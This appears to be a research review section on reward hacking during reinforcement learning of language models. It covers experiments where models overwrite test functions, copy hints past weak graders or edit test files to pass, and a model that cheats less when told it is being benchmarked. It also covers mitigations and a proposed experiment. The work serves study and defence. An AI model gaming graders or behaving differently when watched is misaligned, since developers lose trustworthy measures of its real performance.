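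Some evidence supports the reply that developers have changed how they train their models. Mythos Preview cheated on fewer impossible tasks than Opus 4.6 did, even though such tasks can't become easy. Models of similar ability also differ widely. Across the whole TextArena benchmark, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex won 52.3% and 52.6% of the games in which they didn't cheat, but GPT-5.4 cheated in 8.5% of its runs and GPT-5-Codex in 23.3%. (This win rate may overstate the ability of a model that cheats in its hardest games, since it leaves those games out.) The weakest of the 12 models, Gemma 4 31B, won only 39.6% of its honest games but cheated in only 9.0% of its runs. Difficulty may change how often a given model cheats, but it explains little of the difference between models, so training could explain much of it.

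The objection still applies to benchmarks with solvable tasks, and the reply to it is limited because several models from 2026 cheated on *ImpossibleBench* nearly every time. A fairer comparison would raise the difficulty until each model solved the same share of tasks without cheating. The adjustable games in TextArena would allow that.

A model may also cheat less because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Part of Fable 5.2's low score on other tests could therefore reflect suspicion of being watched. The model also cheated on a standard coding task with a flawed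 grader after peralice raised the target score to make it harder to reach. The experiment included only one such task and no run at the original target, so it can't show whether the higher target caused the cheating.

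## Training experiments with exploitable graders

To test whether training causes cheating, researchers train a model against a grader with a known flaw. They also run a stricter check, which doesn't affect the reward, to count how many rewarded responses solve the task.

### A test function the model can overwrite

In December 2025, a research team trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Each prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but didn't point out that a response could replace this function. The trainer defined `run_tests()` before running the model's code, so a response could redefine it to check nothing and still get full reward.

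The team used GRPO with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. It had already removed the problems that the model solved in all 16 trial attempts, and the model solved the remaining problems about 20% of the time. The team notes that the problems had to be fairly difficult for exploits to emerge within a reasonable number of steps.

Before training, only 0.09% of responses used or attempted the exploit. At that rate, exploits appear on average 0.23 times per step, or once every four or five steps, and there is a 10% chance that the first ten steps contain none. But a single exploit can strongly affect the update, since an exploit among 15 failures gets an advantage of +3.87.

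In every run, exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. Going from 0.09% to even 25% takes about eight doublings, so the exploit rate must have doubled about every 10 to 12 steps. After 200 steps, the model used the exploit in 79% of its responses to new problems, even though the test function's name changed each time in the evaluation.

Another 14% of responses solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test function. This makes sense if the model can't reliably write correct code. Overwriting the tests raises the pass rate on any problem the model sometimes fails, for example from 0.5 to 1 on a problem it solves half the time. Once nearly every response overwrites the tests, the reward no longer depends on whether the rest of the code works. In some runs, correct solutions with overwritten tests then became rarer, and responses that overwrote the tests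 without solving the problem became more common.

The learning signal would have been strong while the exploit was taking over, because when half the responses use the exploit and most of the others fail, almost every group contains both rewarded and unrewarded responses. Ackermann and colleagues also saw the gradient grow as reward hacking set in. As the first safety claim predicts, saturation eventually removed the pressure to exploit further in this experiment, but only after the exploit had spread from problems the model couldn't solve to problems it could.

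### Removing exploits from the batch

The team also tried to prevent the takeover with classifiers that flag exploits. In one version, the trainer removed every flagged response before calculating the advantages. Unlike DAPO's filter, this one removed individual responses and did not replace them.

In one run, the classifier eventually flagged more than half of the responses. Removing them shrank the batch and gave the few missed exploits more influence, and exploiting took over within a few steps. The GRPO formula explains why a few missed exploits can have a large effect. Suppose a group of 16 contains nine exploits and seven failures. The multiplier on its update is about 0.50. If the classifier removes eight of the exploits, the multiplier falls to 0.33. The update weakens by only a third because the remaining exploit's advantage rises from +0.88 to +2.65.

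Dynamic sampling keeps the batch at full size, so it avoids this particular failure, but it still lets through every lone exploit among failures.

Exploiting also rose slowly to 0.9% under removal even when the team replaced the classifier with the stricter check, which flagged every exploit correctly. Responses that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests stayed in the batch and became more common. Deducting reward from exploits instead of removing them kept the rate near zero. A deduction gives the exploit a negative advantage, while removal only stops training from reinforcing it. Similarly, when DAPO discards a group of 16 exploits, it doesn't penalize them.

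### When right and wrong answers both pass

Moya and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the exploit was already common at the start. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, giving a 12-digit answer. The grader checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed.

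Qwen2-0.5B was first fine-tuned on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers, then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds. Each round used two prompts, with eight responses to each. The accuracy figures below are averages over five runs. The shares of unanimous groups are calculated from those averages, assuming that every prompt has the average pass rate. The real shares were probably somewhat higher, because pass rates vary between prompts.

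| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the grader accepts | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Responses that are correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| All-pass groups | 5% | 95% |
| All-fail groups if the grader checked every digit | 5% | 84% |

The model moved towards the exploit because copying never fails, while an honest attempt can get the last pair wrong. The wrong answers in the fine-tuning data probably contributed to this shift. They were correct answers with the last digit changed, so penalizing such a response also discouraged the working that leads to a correct one.

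By the end, both groups in a round would be all-pass about nine times out of ten, and the trainer then skips the update. The mixed groups that disappeared could not have corrected the model, because copying never failed. Saturation therefore leaves the model as it is, still getting almost every answer wrong while earning full reward almost every time.

The last row of the table shows why repairing the grader afterwards may not help much. A grader that checked all 12 digits would reject nearly everything the model now writes, so every response would fail in 84% of groups, and those groups would produce no signal either. The other 16% could still teach the model to solve the task. But in a second set of runs, only 0.5% of responses were correct by the end, so only about 4% of groups would produce a signal. Dynamic sampling would then require sampling about 25 prompts for every group kept.

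Moya and colleagues prevented the collapse with audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. They used the audit results to subtract from each update the direction that makes known exploits more likely. The final responses were 97.2% correct when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2% correct when they audited a quarter of the accepted responses, or about 72 labels per run.

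This correction can work when every GRPO advantage is zero, because a group where every response passes may contain both exploits and correct answers. But it also compares each response with the rest of its group, so it would be zero too if all eight responses were exploits and the audit caught every one. Audits of this kind therefore have to start while the model still gives some correct answers, as they did here.

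The experiment provides little evidence about how exploits arise, because the fine-tuning data contained many of them. In simulations of a simpler learner, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of accepted responses that were exploits. At 10%, correctness rose with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### Exploits that work on many prompts

Overwriting the tests worked on every LeetCode problem, whereas a grader flaw such as a missing test case affects only one. *Wrong the Same Way* tests whether this difference determines if training amplifies or suppresses a wrong answer.

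The experiment used a network with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that the researchers could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It learned to multiply single digits, using 64 prompts. For each prompt, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of grader errors constant.

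A simplified calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose that the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every prompt, that every prompt has pass rate $p$, and that learning on one prompt carries over equally to all the others. Where the grader accepts the answer, its reward is $1-p$ above average. Where the grader rejects it, its reward is $p$ below average. If a share $u$ of prompts accept it, the average push is

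$$u(1-p) - (1-u)\,p = u - p.$$

Training amplifies the answer if $u > p$ and suppresses it if $u < p$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign.

This makes saturation helpful. At a pass rate of 0.3, training amplifies an exploit that works on 60% of prompts, but at 0.9 it suppresses the same exploit. An exploit can therefore spread early in a run and die out later, unless it works on every prompt and so is never penalised.

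The results broadly agree. At the start, the wrong answer made up about 13% of the accepted probability on an average prompt. By the end of training, its share was:

| Training method | Accepted on 1 prompt in 64 | Accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients with Adam | 3% | 16% |
| Exact gradients without Adam | 5% | 100% |
| GRPO with groups of eight | about 3% | about 79% |

When the researchers gave every prompt its own copy of the network, so that learning on one couldn't affect another, the number of prompts sharing an error no longer made a difference. The results also depended on the learning rate. With Adam, training at the two highest rates amplified even errors accepted on a single prompt. The 16% in the table is an average over ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%.

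The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same pass rate, which contradicts the second safety claim. If easy prompts are saturated and hard ones aren't, an easy prompt can suppress an exploit only when the model tries it there and fails. A model that learns to use the exploit only on hard prompts with weak graders avoids this suppression. In the experiment, too, suppression was weaker when the model gave the wrong answer mostly on prompts where the grader accepted it.

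The practical lesson for developers is to fix the grader flaws that many prompts share. Two repairs removed the same number of grader errors, but one corrected a wrong answer shared by all prompts and the other corrected scattered ones. Fixing the shared error left the model more accurate than fixing the scattered ones, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 points at a higher one. The reward stayed above 97% after either repair, so developers couldn't have told from the training log which was better. It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, since their exploits are seldom one identical string and the researchers planted these errors.

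### A testbed where exploits barely spread

Some attempts to produce reward hacking fail. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters under many settings. The models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for one.

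In one example run, the gap between the flawed grader's scores and a secure grader's scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that gap overstates the cheating, because many of the supposed exploits were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models that learn to exploit one problem don't readily exploit others. It fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. Without being told to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them about 25% of the time, while Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5% of the time.

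The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the LeetCode tests in every run. The number of problems each exploit works on may matter more. If the 26 kinds of exploit are spread evenly, each works on about 29 problems, or 4% of the total, whereas overwriting the tests worked on every LeetCode problem. By the reasoning in *Wrong the Same Way*, training should suppress exploits that work on so few problems, at least if the model also tries them where they fail. This is a conjecture, since EleutherAI didn't vary how many problems each exploit worked on. EleutherAI also doesn't name the training algorithm, so it may not have been group-relative.

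### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

A model can also learn an exploit from the examples it imitates before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model could edit both its solution file and the test file, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or making the test always succeed.

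Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to exploit the grader. The others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not learned to exploit the grader on 15,599 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini, before training them with GRPO. All of these responses had passed the tests, and about 1.2% were exploits. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began exploiting the grader within 100 steps of GRPO and reached exploit rates of 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B used an exploit in 96% of its responses. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to exploit the grader, and the exploit rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

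Removing the exploits from the examples before fine-tuning kept exploiting near zero for the whole GRPO run, so the exploits came from the examples. That run also ended with the highest share of correct solutions of any version, about 78%. In another test with 2,000 examples, exploiting started later when 5% of them were exploits than when 10% or 20% were.

The time a run takes to find an exploit suggests why so few fine-tuning examples can matter. If a model would use an exploit once in 100,000 responses, a run with 256 responses per step would find one about every 390 steps, and many runs end before that. At the LeetCode model's starting rate of 0.09%, it would find one every four or five steps. Fine-tuning only has to make an exploit common enough for GRPO to find, and the advantage formula then reinforces it. This also helps reconcile the accounts that training inherits reward hacking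 and that training amplifies it. GRPO can only amplify what it samples, so the starting model largely determines which exploits are available.

Khalifa and colleagues report that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a difficult problem. Keeping every response that passed let those exploits into the training data before reinforcement learning began.

During GRPO, some models started using exploits when their real accuracy stopped improving, which fits the second safety claim. Others stopped solving puzzles they had previously solved. That also makes sense, because an exploit that always passes earns more reward on average than a method that works only 80% of the time.

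### The same exploit on easier and harder problems

The second safety claim predicts that a given exploit should spread faster when the prompts are harder. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models with their own maths solutions, gives one reason. If a model solves a problem correctly with probability $\alpha$ and the grader accepts a wrong response with probability $\epsilon$, the share of passing responses that are wrong is

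$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

Suppose the grader accepts 1% of wrong responses on every problem. Wrong responses then make up 0.1% of the passes on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, 8% on one it solves 10% of the time, and half on one it solves 1% of the time. If tests for easy tasks are more lenient, as the audit of SWE-Gym suggests, these shares differ less.

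*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested the prediction in training. The experiments used the LeetCode exploit with the same model and group size, varied problem difficulty, and were each repeated with ten random seeds. Including easier problems reduced exploiting, with or without a classifier to penalise it. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps changed little, which suggests that easier problems did more than delay exploiting from taking over.

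The advantage formula predicts this effect. In a large group where a share $c$ of the honest attempts pass, a rare exploit gets an advantage of about $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$. This is 3.0 when 10% pass, 1.4 when 35% pass, and 0.33 when 90% pass. In these runs, exploiting broke out when the solve rate was roughly 35%.

Lyu and colleagues found that seeded exploits took hold only on hard prompts, which fits this pattern. Their grader was a language model, and they used a fairly strict threshold for an exploit taking hold: the share of responses that used the exploit, were wrong and still passed had to rise by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

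The order of the prompts also affects exploitation. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems whose grader had two known flaws, and recorded when exploits first made up half of all responses. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse, while a different order let training continue for 96.6% longer before exploits reached that share.

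This result is particularly relevant because saturation also moves training from easy prompts to hard ones. One possible reason for the result is that the late batches contain few problems on which an honest attempt can earn reward. The comparison isn't exact, because under saturation easy prompts stay in the pool and occasionally produce a mixed group, whereas a fixed order leaves them behind.

Deng and colleagues also found that exploits took over sooner when the model wrote more responses per prompt. The whole collection averages about 257 responses per step, so larger groups probably meant fewer prompts per step rather than more responses. An exploit would then appear just as often, but if it were the only one in its group, it would get about twice as much advantage in a group of 64 as in a group of 16. Larger groups keep nearly saturated prompts useful for longer, but earlier takeover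 by exploits may be one of their drawbacks.

A higher initial exploit rate didn't reliably lead to an earlier takeover by exploits, so the training recipe matters as well as the starting model.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same prompts, one with a lenient grader and one with a strict grader. The tasks ask for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", but the lenient grader also accepts a list of the trains that go east. The strict grader renames the trains before checking, so a list fails. With the lenient grader, the reward and the strict grader's score rose together until about step 250. The strict grader's score then levelled off while the reward kept rising, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero.

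The timing is consistent with the model turning to the shortcut after learning what it could from the easier tasks. But the shortcut may itself have stopped the honest progress, and the experiment had only one run per grader. In the tests of finished models, 458 of 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels, though GPT-5 Nano, a small model, produced about three quarters of the total.

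### How to test the effect of saturation directly

These experiments support the part of the safety claim about difficulty. No published study seems to have compared training with and without dynamic sampling on the same exploit, so there is no direct test of whether filtering out mastered prompts increases reward hacking.

The LeetCode set-up would suit such a test, because the exploit is known and a program can detect it. Researchers would first sort the problems into easy, middling and hard by the model's pass rate, and then compare four versions of training:

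| Version | What happens to unanimous groups | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | They stay in the batch | Baseline |
| Dynamic sampling | Any other prompts replace them | Measures the total effect of filtering |
| Plain GRPO with a larger batch | They stay, but the batch has as many mixed groups as under dynamic sampling | Measures the effect of extra sampling |
| Dynamic sampling with a reserve | New prompts with pass rates near 0.5 replace them | Keeps the pressure from moving to hard prompts |

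The larger batch is necessary because dynamic sampling increases the number of responses the model generates. In the earlier example of a mostly saturated pool, the trainer needed 5.3 prompts for every group it kept. At a starting rate of 0.09%, the model would produce about 1.2 exploits per step, compared with 0.23 under plain GRPO. Exploits could spread in fewer updates because the model samples them sooner, even if difficulty has no effect. If so, the larger batch should produce the same result as dynamic sampling. If difficulty also matters, exploits should spread more slowly in the version with the reserve.

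Researchers should compare the versions both after equal numbers of updates and after equal numbers of responses. They could also add a version that uses Gan and colleagues' doubled advantage for rare passes. If lone exploits on hard prompts drive the takeover, this change should speed it up.

The experiments should also vary which problems the exploit works on. In one set of runs it could work on every problem, like a flaw in the software that runs all the tests. In another it could work only on the hard problems, like weak tests on particular tasks. Fine-tuning on a few examples of the exploit beforehand, as in *Countdown-Code*, would give every run the same starting exploit rate and make the result depend less on when the first exploit happens to appear.

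Runs of the same version would still differ by chance. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the typical time at which exploits would take over in another five, the prediction was off by 24% on average. Each version would therefore need at least ten runs. A 200-step run of the original experiment took about three hours on four GPUs, so ten runs of the plain version would take around 120 GPU hours, and the versions with extra sampling would take several times as long.

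Researchers should log the prompt's difficulty and the number of honest passes, exploits and failures in each group. They could then see whether exploits first become common on hard prompts and later spread to easy ones. Difficulty would also have to vary independently of other prompt features, as the number of guesses does in the Wordle games of Roth and colleagues, because hard coding problems may differ from easy ones in length or in the quality of their tests. Finally, they could repair the grader once exploits have become dominant, continue training, and measure how many groups still contain a correct response.
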